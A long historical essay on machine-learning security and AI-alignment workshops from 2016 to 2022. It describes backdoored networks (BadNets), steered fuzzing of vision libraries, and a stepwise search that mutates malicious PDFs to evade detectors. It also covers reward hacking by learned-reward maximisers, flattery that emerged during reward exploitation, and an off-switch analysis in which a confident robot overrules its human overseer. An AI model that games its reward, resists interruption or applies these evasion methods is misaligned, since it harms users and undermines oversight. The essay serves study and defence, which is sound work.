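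An attacker who knows more can do more damage, even with the same abilities. Suppose a camera has to read a traffic light that is red or green equally often, and a vandal can cover either the top lamp or the bottom one. If the vandal has to choose before knowing which lamp will be lit, the best plan is to choose at random. The vandal then covers the lit lamp half the time, and the camera has to guess. Half of those guesses are wrong, so 25% of all readings are wrong. A vandal who can wait to see which lamp is lit always covers that one, so every reading is a guess and 50% are wrong. This is why security researchers insist on stating what an attacker knows. Mansour reported efficient, near-optimal strategies for the predictor in both versions.

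The organisers gave the first 75 minutes after lunch to security. Doug Tygar, a Berkeley computer scientist, spoke first. He had co-written *The security of machine learning*, the 2010 article that Amodei and colleagues cited. The programme lists no title for his talk (Tygar, 2016). Goodfellow (2016) followed with *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. He had moved from Google to OpenAI that year, and his biography mentioned his work on machine learning security and OpenAI's aim of building safe AI. The NIPS workshop Adversarial Training, held the same day in another room, covered generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow had invented. Octavian Suciu of the University of Maryland ended the session with a contributed talk on software bugs.

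In the afternoon, Anca Dragan of Berkeley gave a talk titled *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016). Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford then described building and validating a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A contributed talk on "selfish experts" was about forecasters with their own interests, and Sculley returned to present a tool for debugging machine learning programs. The day ended with a panel on the challenges of making machine learning reliable in practice.

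Judging by titles and abstracts, two of the invited talks were about adversaries, Tygar's very probably was too, and one was about objectives. No title refers to advanced AI or long-term risk.

CSER counted 29 papers "in AI safety" at the workshop. If that is the number of accepted papers, CSER applied the label loosely, since the talks included a debugger and a set of software vulnerabilities that Amodei and colleagues would have classed as a security problem. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, for the Future of Life Institute, that the workshop "also covered long-term problems", and picked out only three of its papers as relevant to long-term safety. Her list was a selection of highlights, so the workshop may have had more such papers.

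### An attack on the code around the model

Suciu's talk was based on *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017). Stevens and colleagues looked for bugs in the program that runs a model, whereas most research on attacks assumes that the program computes the model correctly and looks for inputs that the model itself gets wrong. Their attacker can read the source code, which is realistic for open-source software, and controls some of the inputs but cannot stop honest users from supplying others. The attacker's main aim is to make the system give wrong answers without anyone noticing, while most people who exploit software bugs want to take over the computer.

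They went through the parts of a typical learning program and asked what a bug in each could do. For example, a training program repeatedly measures the model's error and adjusts the model to reduce it, stopping when the error is small enough. Dividing zero by zero produces a special value called "not a number", and any further arithmetic on that value gives the same result. If an attacker can make the error come out as "not a number" every time, the program may run forever without improving the model. A bug that corrupts memory can be worse, because it could let an attacker alter everyone's training data, whereas an attacker who poisons the data ordinarily controls only the records they contributed.

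Bugs of this kind are hard to find because nothing visibly breaks. The usual method is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash, but a face detector doesn't crash when it misses a face. Stevens and colleagues got around this with what they called steered fuzzing. They gave the fuzzing tool an image containing a face that OpenCV, a widely used vision library, could detect. They then changed the program so that a crash while reading the image file looked like a normal exit, and so that the program deliberately crashed whenever it failed to find a face. As a result, the only crashes left for the tool to find were missed faces.

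The tool produced an image that was plainly still a face to a person but that OpenCV did not recognise as one. A bug in how the library rendered the image gave the detector a different picture from the one a person would see. The paper reports seven bugs in total: three in OpenCV, two in the malware-clustering program Malheur, and one each in the learning library Scikit-Learn and the archive library that Malheur uses. Six were exploitable. When the paper was written, OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged its three vulnerabilities but had not fixed them.

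Stevens and colleagues claim that attacks exploiting software bugs are "strictly more powerful" than classic adversarial ones. This fairly describes what an attacker can do with a serious bug. But a programmer can repair a bug in an image library, and by 2016 nobody had a comparable repair for the weakness that Szegedy and colleagues had found in the networks themselves. The result matters more for defences, because the proof behind a certified defence assumes that the software computes the model faithfully and offers no protection when it does not.

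### Fear, off switches and manipulated rewards

The three papers on Krakovna's list all concern reinforcement learning problems that can arise without an attacker. Lipton and colleagues studied a failure in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will bring. Such a network learns from its own experience, so once it has learned to avoid a disaster, disasters disappear from its training data. Over time it forgets how bad they were and repeats the mistake. The network's success thus causes a distribution shift, much like the one the organisers described when they asked about training data that depends on a system's behaviour. Lipton and colleagues proposed "intrinsic fear", a second model that estimates how likely each state is to lead to catastrophe within some number of steps. The learner then treats dangerous states as less rewarding even when it no longer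 encounters disasters.

Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns what its reward should be while trying to earn that reward. Such an agent may have an incentive to influence what it learns. For example, suppose an assistant can always tidy a desk but can write a good report only half the time. If it is rewarded for doing whatever its owner ends up asking for, it scores higher by persuading the owner to ask for a tidy desk. Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to reduce this incentive.

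Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell presented a poster called "Should Robots Have Off Switches?". According to Krakovna, it examined some adverse effects of giving robots an incentive to comply. The poster built on *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which defines a game between a person and a robot. The robot's reward is the same as the person's, but the robot doesn't know at first what the person wants. In the off-switch version, the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Hadfield-Menell was an organiser of the workshop, and Milli became one in 2017.

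A simple example shows how such effects can arise. Suppose the robot assigns a 75% chance to an action being worth +4 to the person and a 25% chance to it being worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average, because the person stops every bad action. So an uncertain robot does better by leaving the off switch in human hands.

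If the person misjudges a fraction *e* of actions, stopping good ones and allowing bad ones, waiting is worth 3 − 4*e*. Once *e* exceeds a quarter, this falls below 2, and a robot that always complies serves the person worse than one that goes ahead without waiting. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 1.4.

That calculation depends on the robot's beliefs being right, but a misspecified model could make them wrong. If only 25% of such actions are really good, acting at once loses 2 on average, while waiting for the same error-prone person loses 0.6. The robot would still act, because it calculates that waiting would lower its payoff by an average of 0.6 per decision.

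## Two workshops at NIPS 2017: computer security on Friday, aligned AI on Saturday

At NIPS in Long Beach, California, in December 2017, two workshops divided the subject that Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild had tried to cover in a single day. Machine Learning and Computer Security met on Friday 8 December and Aligned Artificial Intelligence on Saturday 9 December. Only Jacob Steinhardt helped to organise both, and only Ian Goodfellow, who had returned to Google from OpenAI, had a talk on both programmes. On Saturday Goodfellow argued that the two subjects depended on each other, because a system that maximises a learned measure of what people want ends up probing that measure for mistakes, as an attacker would.

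### Two calls for papers

According to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, Steinhardt organised the Friday workshop with Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. They wrote that computer security relies on well-defined attack models and proofs, and that a comparable science for machine learning had been hard to build. Attackers can attack a learned system in many ways, and no clear formal definitions of security suited such systems. Learned systems also lack a clear attack surface (the set of points where an outsider can reach a system), because it is hard to trace where their data comes from. For example, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail takes in data from everyone who writes to them, whereas a web server has a fairly short list of ways in.

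The *Call for Papers* lists nine topics, several of which would have suited AISec, such as spam detection, data poisoning, adversarial examples and model stealing. Others were more theoretical, including formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. The organisers also invited work on bugs in machine learning software, the subject of Octavian Suciu's talk in Barcelona, and "strategic analysis of present or future security / misuse risks". Amodei and colleagues had treated security and abuse separately the year before, but the Friday organisers wanted work on both. They asked authors to explain clearly how their work related to security, for instance by describing an attack model.

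The Saturday organisers were Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. In NIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* they started from people, whose incentives often conflict with those of the people they work for, and argued that artificial agents would bring similar trouble. Their example was reward hacking. They named three challenges:

- learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, from feedback, from demonstrations or by inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out someone's goals from their behaviour
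- engineering reliable systems that cope with distribution shift, misspecified models or adversarial data
- dealing with bounded rationality, the limits on what people and machines can know and work out, as when instructions are incomplete or users make mistakes

The Saturday call's wording on reliability comes almost unchanged from the Reliable Machine Learning calls, and like them it lists attackers as one of several sources of bad data. The Friday workshop came close to requiring that submissions involve an attacker. The Saturday organisers welcomed any submission that dealt with value alignment.

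### Two programmes

| | Machine Learning and Computer Security | Aligned Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problem | No clear attack surface or formal definitions of security | Systems that pursue the wrong objective |
| Main subjects | Attacks in training and use, verification, bugs, misuse, learning for security | Learning rewards, reliable engineering, bounded rationality |
| Place of the attacker | Authors had to explain the link to security | "Adversarial data", one of three threats to reliability |
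| Invited talks | Security at a payments company, international security, adversarial examples, games with bots, privacy, verification, robust optimisation | Side effects, adversarial robustness, contracts, human feedback, human judgement, reward functions |

The Friday programme began with machine learning for security. Alan Qi described how Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, used it, and two contributed talks covered the domain names that malware generates and the detection of intruders in cloud systems. The last session covered formal definitions and verification, with talks by Kamalika Chaudhuri on privacy when people's data are correlated, Clark Barrett on verifying deep networks and Ludwig Schmidt on robust optimisation.

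Most of Saturday's speakers did not discuss attackers, and only Goodfellow's talk had the word "adversarial" in its title. Satinder Singh spoke about how an agent should choose questions to ask its user about side effects. Hadrien Hendrikx presented work on interrupting agents in groups, where an agent that has no reason to avoid being interrupted itself may still have a reason to stop people from interrupting another agent. For example, a self-driving car stuck behind another car loses time whenever somebody stops the car in front, so it has a reason to prevent this. Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Jan Leike all spoke about learning from people, and the day ended with an informal discussion of open problems in alignment.

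### Friday's prizes and Allan Dafoe

The organisers had advertised one best paper award of $1,000, but the programme names two winners, one for attack and one for defence. *BadNets*, by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, won the attack prize, as NYU, their university, confirmed in *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*. A BadNet is a neural network with a backdoor. It works normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a small mark on an image, and then gives the answer the attacker wanted. A company that downloads a trained network, or pays somebody else to train one, will probably not notice the backdoor, because its ordinary tests do not contain the trigger. The attack fits the organisers' complaint about attack surfaces, since it comes through a supplier the victim may never have thought about.

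Zico Kolter and Eric Wong won the defence prize for a certified defence. Suppose a classifier gives dogs negative scores and cats positive ones, and an attacker's permitted changes to a picture of a dog could move its score anywhere between −3 and −0.5. Finding that exact range takes a lot of computation, so Kolter and Wong compute a wider one that is certain to contain it, say −4 to −0.1. All of it lies below zero, which proves that no permitted change can make the classifier label the dog a cat. If the wider range had reached +0.2, the method would have given no guarantee, even though no successful attack existed. They therefore train the network to keep these wider ranges on the correct side of zero. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists their paper among the certified defences whose proofs hold only for one norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of the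 original by one particular measure.

Before these two papers, Allan Dafoe (2017) spoke on *International Security and the AI Revolution* in a session on machine learning, cybersecurity and society, which Steinhardt chaired. Dafoe is a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI. In a talk with a similar title in Boston that year, he argued that superhuman AI in strategically relevant areas was likely within several decades, and that it could destabilise international politics and pose existential risks. If he made the same argument in Long Beach, then the security workshop heard more about existential risk than the aligned AI workshop did, judging by the titles of Saturday's talks. His subject fits the call's topic on strategic analysis, but hardly its request for an attack model.

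### Krakovna's account of the conference

Viktoriya Krakovna, who reviewed the conference for the Future of Life Institute, had the impression that near-term AI safety had become mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She classed the machine learning security workshops and Kate Crawford's keynote on fairness as near-term safety, and the Aligned AI workshop as long-term safety. She therefore counted security as part of safety, which the Friday organisers had not done in their call. Because she works on long-term safety and was reporting an impression, her review is better evidence of how a safety researcher sorted the programme than of what most people at NIPS thought.

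Krakovna's favourite Saturday talks were Goodfellow's and one by Gillian Hadfield, who compared objectives for machines with contracts between people. No contract covers every event, because the people writing it cannot foresee everything or define every term exactly, and each side has an incentive to exploit the gaps. Designers of artificial agents face the same difficulties, which lead to side effects and reward hacking. Krakovna thought the designers' problem looked harder, because people negotiating a contract share some common sense that artificial agents lack.

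### Goodfellow's argument on Saturday

Goodfellow's (2017) main claim in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* is that anyone who wants "to use alignment as a means of guaranteeing safety" probably has to solve the problem of adversarial robustness first.

He began by defining alignment broadly. If it means learning and respecting human preferences, he said, many people had been working on it for decades, because an image classifier learns people's preferences about how to sort pictures. This definition lets evidence about image classifiers count as evidence about alignment. The argument only needs both kinds of model to share a weakness, and there is little reason to expect the harder task to produce a more robust model, even though a preference about what to call a picture is far simpler than a preference about how a powerful machine should behave.

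Goodfellow then turned to reinforcement learning. When designers cannot write down a reward, they can train a model to predict it from human judgements. His example was work by Christiano and others in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to a backflip. Goodfellow agreed that such methods make reinforcement learning work better, and asked whether they also make it robust.

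His answer was close to what Amodei and colleagues had written about reward hacking in 2016. An agent that maximises a learned reward looks for behaviour that scores well, and some behaviour scores well only because the model overrates it. Goodfellow illustrated this by maximising a model's estimate that people would call an image an aeroplane. He concluded that maximising reward puts a system's low-level parts "under exactly the same situation as adversarial attack", and that current systems fail often and badly there.

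He also considered a gentler approach, in which a system would only imitate things that people have already liked instead of looking for the best possible thing. Generative models do this by producing new examples that resemble their training data. He thought this was easier but still notoriously difficult. One such model had learned to include floating symbols with cats, presumably because so many cat pictures online have captions.

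### A rare error and a thorough search

Suppose an assistant can give 10,000 different answers to a request, and a learned reward model scores each one. The true values of 9,999 answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the model scores them all correctly. The remaining answer tells the user to delete the only copy of their files. Its true value is −100, but the model gives it 11. The model's average error is about 0.01 points, and someone who checks 1,000 answers at random has a 90% chance of finding no errors.

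The assistant draws some answers at random, with repeats allowed, and gives the user the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Chance of giving the bad answer | Average score from the model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.09 | 8.98 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.91 | 8.81 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.09 | −0.48 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10.63 | −59.5 |

A little searching helps a great deal, but too much does harm. The model's score keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watches only the score sees steady progress. An assistant that compared all 10,000 answers would choose the bad one every time, even if nobody attacked it.

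The numbers are unrealistic in one way, since a real reward model makes many errors of different sizes and seldom a single disastrous one. The effect still has the same direction, because any system that picks the highest of many imperfect scores tends to pick answers that were scored too high.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

An obvious remedy is for the model to attach a margin of error to each score and for the assistant to rank answers cautiously, by the score minus the margin. The best ordinary answer, with a score of 10 and a margin of 1, then has an adjusted score of 9. If the bad answer has a score of 11 and a margin of 3, its adjusted score is 8 and the assistant avoids it.

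Goodfellow objected that models are often much more confident on adversarial examples than on ordinary inputs they handle correctly. If the bad answer's margin is only 0.1, it ranks at 10.9, and caution increases its lead over the best ordinary answer from 1 point to 1.9.

He cited work from 2017 by Hadfield-Menell, who had opened the workshop that morning, as an example of a proposal that depends on an agent having low confidence in some situations. With the payoffs used in the off-switch game in the previous section, the robot leaves the decision to a person only if the person's error rate is below the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong, which was a quarter. If an adversarial example raises the robot's confidence to 99.9%, it will overrule anyone who errs more than once in a thousand decisions.

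Krakovna saw the same difficulty in inverse reward design, another proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presented at the main conference. Their robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and assumes only that the reward led to good behaviour in the training environment. If lava first appears after training, the robot considers rewards that favour, ignore or avoid lava equally likely, and stays away to be safe. Krakovna noted that the defence against reward hacking relies on noticing when sensors that agreed during training start to disagree, which might be much harder in a complex environment. An input that fooled every sensor in the same way would produce no disagreement. She also worried that the robot would avoid everything new, including gold.

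### Doubts about the argument

Goodfellow said in the talk that he did not think alignment was the only way to make systems safe, or necessarily the best one. His reasons were that people differ in their values, some have bad ones, and learning human preferences means modelling a black box, whereas a designer could work out from first principles how to build a system that has little impact or takes only actions that can be undone. He added that alignment may not be necessary, since people coexist and cooperate without being fully aligned. His main claim is conditional, so somebody who relies on limited impact for safety can accept the whole argument and continue with that approach.

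He also said that adversarial examples in the "max-norm ball", where no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, were "not the real problem", although most research on defences used that setting. For alignment, he wanted researchers to study the inputs that reward maximisers will visit, which need not be close to any existing picture. In his 2018 overview, Goodfellow called the norm ball a "toy game". Researchers had adopted it because a slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so nobody has to label it again.

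The claim that a maximiser is in "exactly" an attacker's position is too strong. An attacker wants the model to be wrong, while a maximiser seeks a high score whether or not the score is correct. Attackers can also often inspect a model's parameters, which an agent learning by trial and error may never see. But the maximiser has the advantage of moving second when a designer trains a reward model, freezes it and then lets an agent optimise against it. Goodfellow's overview notes that a defender who moves after the attacker usually wins, because the defender can train on the attacks, and that defence is extremely difficult when the defender moves first.

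It also matters which part of a system is vulnerable. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a later essay on the same problem, argues that the most worrying vulnerabilities are in the helper systems that people use to train or check a main system, such as a reward model, because a flaw in a helper can spoil the main system's goals. A main system that has good goals but that outsiders can still trick would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could repair itself. This argument narrows Goodfellow's claim, because it makes the robustness of the reward model more urgent than that of the agent.

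### A defence that failed within months

On Friday, Goodfellow (2017), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, explained how an attacker can train a copy of somebody else's model and use it to prepare attacks. He did not mention alignment. On Saturday he replaced most of that material with an argument that alignment researchers should care about adversarial examples. He ended with two defences he had also presented on Friday and a warning of "a long road ahead".

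One defence was thermometer encoding, which he had developed with Jacob Buckman, Aurko Roy and Colin Raffel. It was based on his view that networks are "too linear", so that many small changes to the input add up. Making a whole network less linear makes it hard to train, so they changed only the input. They replaced the single number for a pixel's brightness with a row of switches that turn on in order as brightness increases, like mercury rising in a thermometer. With ten switches, a brightness of 0.48 turns on four. Lowering it to 0.45 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.52 turns on a fifth. On Friday he acknowledged that the method slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images and helped only a little against attacks prepared on another model.

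Two months later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke it. Attackers usually calculate the gradient, which is how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and change the pixels accordingly. The switches make the gradient useless because most tiny changes have no effect. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards, but replaced the switches with a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. The result was slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, thermometer encoding alone had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Buckman and colleagues had also proposed combining it with adversarial training. A network that Madry and others had defended by adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under the same limit.

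Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose inventors claimed, but did not prove, that they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven shared this weakness because they relied in some way on hiding the gradient, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Goodfellow's other defence, ensemble adversarial training, trains a network on adversarial examples prepared against other networks. Athalye and colleagues left it out because its inventors claimed protection only against attackers who cannot see inside the model. Anish Athalye had given a demonstration at the Friday workshop, and Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on the attacks, had served on its programme committee.

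The failure removed one of Goodfellow's remedies and supported his premise that nobody knew how to make these models robust. It also makes his conclusion more uncomfortable, because he had cited *Adversarial Spheres*, a 2017 paper by Gilmer and others, for arguments that sufficiently accurate models may not be feasible. If they are not, telling alignment researchers to solve robustness first comes close to telling them that alignment cannot guarantee safety.

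### Learned rewards under pressure, 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has since made reward models a standard part of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to score well while staying close to its starting version. Goodfellow's prediction is now easy to test, and the basic failure does occur. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

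In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly, assuming that such answers are unusual and bad. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation or contained random text in the middle.

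In a simulation by Bukharin and colleagues, where a large reward model stood in for human judgement, the attacker succeeded on every test prompt. They also trained an ordinary model only to maximise reward, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. It produced successful attacks on about 8% of test prompts, or about 1% when they counted only very poor answers. At that level of training, a maximiser was a much weaker adversary than a system built to find errors, so Goodfellow's "exactly" overstated the case.

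Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a contrary case in process reward models, which grade each step of mathematical reasoning. They searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 words or word fragments raised the average score given by one small model, Skywork-1.5B, from 0.24 to 0.95. The same attack failed on another, Qwen-7B, whose average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Qwen-7B gives a solution the score of its worst step, so raising one step's score does not help if another's falls.

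Tiwari and colleagues then trained language models to maximise these rewards and found that Qwen-7B was exploitable after all. Models trained on it learned to write very little, since short solutions have few steps to get wrong. Models trained on Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The trained models were small and the competition problems hard, so the low accuracy alone proves little, but such work should not have earned near-maximum rewards. A reward model can evidently withstand a deliberate attack and still be exploited in a different way during ordinary training.

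Robustness training does seem to help, as Goodfellow's argument implies it should. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data as examples of bad answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, and language models could train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. That shows resistance to one kind of attack, which the ICLR defences were also thought to have. More surprisingly, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that the most heavily hardened reward model was worse than the undefended one at predicting preferences on held-out data, yet language models trained with it turned out better, according to another language model acting as judge. Robustness apparently had a benefit that ordinary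 accuracy didn't measure.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, took an approach closer to intrusion detection. One model searches a frozen reward model for weaknesses while an "auditor" learns to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. After training on ways to cheat at coding tasks, the searching model also became more likely to flatter users, although it received no reward for flattery.

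The evidence on confidence is more mixed. Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models as a measure of uncertainty. Disagreement had almost no relation to quality among ordinary answers (correlation −0.05), but it did mark bad answers among those from their attacker (−0.70). This is encouraging for cautious systems, but the attacker had been trained to make the two models disagree, so its answers were cases where the second model had not been fooled. Goodfellow was worried about inputs that fool a model confidently, and he had pointed out that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a case where caution worked without an attacker trained to cause disagreement. A long, wrong answer scored higher than 99.8% of the others, but a separate caution score flagged it as unlike the training data, probably because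 it ignored the required format. This is one chosen example, and a wrong answer in the right format might have got through.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical result about agents that plan using a learned model of their environment. The paper calls such a model exploitable if, according to the model, one way of behaving is strictly better than another when it is actually worse. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large set of behaviours to choose from, and the corresponding result for reward hacking follows as a special case. The proof shows that a wrongly ordered pair exists, but not that an agent will find it or that the mistake will be serious. For a looser definition of exploitation, the paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before the problem arises.

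## The IEEE Deep Learning and Security Workshop, 2018 to 2022

The Deep Learning and Security Workshop (DLS) first met in San Francisco on 24 May 2018, alongside the Symposium on Security and Privacy, a large security conference run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). AISec, a similar workshop, had by then been running for ten years. The DLS chairs were Nikolaos Vasiloglou of Symantec, an antivirus company, and Roberto Perdisci of the University of Georgia. IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) lists a steering committee of Ian Goodfellow, Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech, and Dawn Song, who had helped organise the security workshop at NIPS five months earlier.

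A separate steering committee oversaw the competition among workshops for places alongside the symposium. DLS was the only newcomer among the six workshops selected. According to Ciocarlie (2018), in *IEEE Computer Society Symposium on Security and Privacy Workshops Report 2018*, about 153 people attended DLS, nearly half of the total for all six. The next largest workshop drew 52.

### A call about malware, a programme about attacks

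The organisers began their call for papers with what machine learning had already done for security, such as detecting spam, finding new families of malware and stopping fraudulent payments, then asked whether deep learning could do better. Only one of their seven research questions mentioned adversaries, and it asked whether deep learning might cope better than older methods with "learning in adversarial environments". The same phrase came last in their list of 21 topics. They did not mention adversarial examples or data poisoning.

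The workshop still received papers on attacks. Judging by their titles, and using the same rule as for AISec, ten of the 21 accepted papers were about the security of machine learning. One of the ten was about security holes in the software that runs deep networks, the subject of Octavian Suciu's talk in Barcelona. Two others are borderline, one on disguising malware's communications and one on a program monitor that resists imitation, and excluding them leaves eight.

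The 2019 organisers rewrote the call to give both subjects equal weight, and named adversarial perturbations, backdoors and membership inference as attacks. The topic list in IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020) included "attacks against deep learning" and "resilient and explainable deep learning". The other 19 topics were still kinds of network or security tasks, and the 2021 organisers reprinted the whole list. The organisers had also become slightly less sure of neural networks, which they called an "essential" tool for security in 2019 and a "promising" one in 2020.

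| Year | Papers | Deep learning for security | Security of deep learning | Share on security of deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 11 | 10 | 48% |
| 2020 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 2021 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The sixth paper of 2021 fits neither column because it was about classifiers given unfamiliar content. The dblp page *40th SP 2019* (2019) lists five papers first, three of them on attacks or robustness.

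The share of papers on the security of deep learning rose, as it did at AISec, but the fall in the total number of papers is at least as striking. The workshop had only six papers in 2021 and four in 2022, so the percentages for those years mean little. The number of papers on the security of deep learning fell from ten to four, and the number on using deep learning for security fell from eleven to none. Some authors may have moved to larger venues, but the programmes do not include a reason for the decline.

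The keynotes continued to cover security applications after most of the papers had moved to other topics. In 2020 Hany Farid of Berkeley described how to detect face-swapped videos by checking whether the person's expressions and head movements match the face. In 2021 Sadia Afroz, who had also helped to run AISec, spoke on attacking commercial malware detectors (IEEE, *4th Deep Learning and Security Workshop*, 2021). She reported that academic attacks aimed only at the machine learning model fail to get past real antivirus products. In 2022 Alina Oprea of Northeastern University spoke on AI for cyber defence.

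### The best paper and Goodfellow's keynote

The best paper of 2018 was *Audio Adversarial Examples*, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley, who had also worked with Anish Athalye on breaking the ICLR defences. It applied the attack to sound instead of pictures. In a targeted attack on a speech-to-text system, the attacker tries to make a recording that the system transcribes as words the attacker has chosen. This is more useful to a criminal than a garbled transcript, because a voice assistant may act on the words it transcribes.

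Goodfellow gave the keynote after lunch, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the overview in which he called the norm ball a "toy game". David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, took that complaint much further in the day's last keynote.

### Evans and the Trojan horse

In the abstract of *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018), Evans said he would argue that the prevailing definitions are probably the wrong ones and may be leading researchers astray. He used Google Scholar to estimate that 1,241.5 papers on adversarial examples would appear in 2018. He thought the underlying problem was thousands of years old, and his first case was the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift when it was really an invading army.

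He used the story to distinguish a classifier's output from the truth. For malware, the truth is what the program does when a victim runs it. For a picture, it is what a person sees. In what he called the oracle definition, the oracle is whatever determines the truth. An altered input is adversarial if the classifier gives it the label the attacker wants and it still behaves like the original in the way the attacker cares about. The two inputs need not look alike, so someone could rebuild a malicious PDF almost completely and it would still count, as long as it did its damage and the detector labelled it harmless.

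The definition suggests an attack, which is to search for any input that satisfies it. Evans described a search that he had carried out with Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi:

1. Start with a malicious PDF and make many copies.
2. Delete, insert or replace randomly chosen parts of each copy, taking the new parts from harmless PDFs.
3. Open each copy in a vulnerable version of Adobe Reader on an isolated virtual machine, and check whether it still behaves maliciously.
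4. Give the copy a fitness of 1 minus the detector's score for maliciousness, or minus infinity if the malicious behaviour has gone.
5. Keep the fittest copies and repeat until one gets past the detector.

A copy that the detector scores at 0.3 therefore has a fitness of 0.7. The search discards any copy that no longer does harm, whatever its score. Evans's group tried the search on 500 malicious files against two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Inserting one particular set of pages was enough to evade detection for 162 of the files, while some others needed long chains of changes.

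Evans then considered two quick repairs. The first was to lower the detector's alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, since the evasive files had scored below 0.5, but his search found files that evaded the new threshold too. The second was to hide the score, so that an attacker learns only whether the detector flags a file. A paper at ACM's 2017 security conference had already shown that this is enough to guide a search. Evans compared such repairs to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He thought defenders should start from what an adversary wants and can do, which he called the second oldest principle in security.

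### His case against measuring small changes

Researchers working on images mostly used another definition, which Evans named after Battista Biggio, a member of the DLS programme committee. Under it, an altered image is adversarial if the model gives it the label the attacker wants and it lies within a fixed distance of the original. The definition assumes that a change this small never alters what the image shows.

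Evans objected that every model with boundaries between classes has adversarial examples in this sense. For example, suppose a program labels a picture "light" if its average brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. It labels a picture with an average of 0.49 "dark". If someone brightens every pixel by 0.02, the average becomes 0.51 and the label becomes "light". Both labels are correct, but with a limit of 0.05 per pixel, the second picture is a successful attack under the distance definition. It is not an attack under the oracle definition, because the correct label changed too.

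Researchers could reply that they set the limit low enough to make such cases rare, which is mostly true for ordinary photographs, since a dog does not become a cat when its pixels change by a few hundredths. But Evans also thought that the usual drawings of the problem were misleading. In a two-dimensional drawing, only a few points lie near a boundary, and each is close to one to three classes. He argued that with thousands of dimensions, every sample lies near a boundary and near every class. If so, finding a wrong answer nearby is weak evidence of how good a model is.

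He also objected that the limit on the attacker is unnatural, because people who write malicious PDFs have no reason to keep a file close to the original. Du and colleagues made the same point about images at AISec later that year.

The last objection was that the definition counted all adversarial examples equally, although some take far less work to find than others. Evans illustrated this with ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates how to change a picture by sending the model many queries. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack needed 60,378 queries per picture on average, but only 15,795 for the 20 easiest. The model classified one aeroplane as a frog after 9,728 queries, but still classified others as aeroplanes after 256,000.

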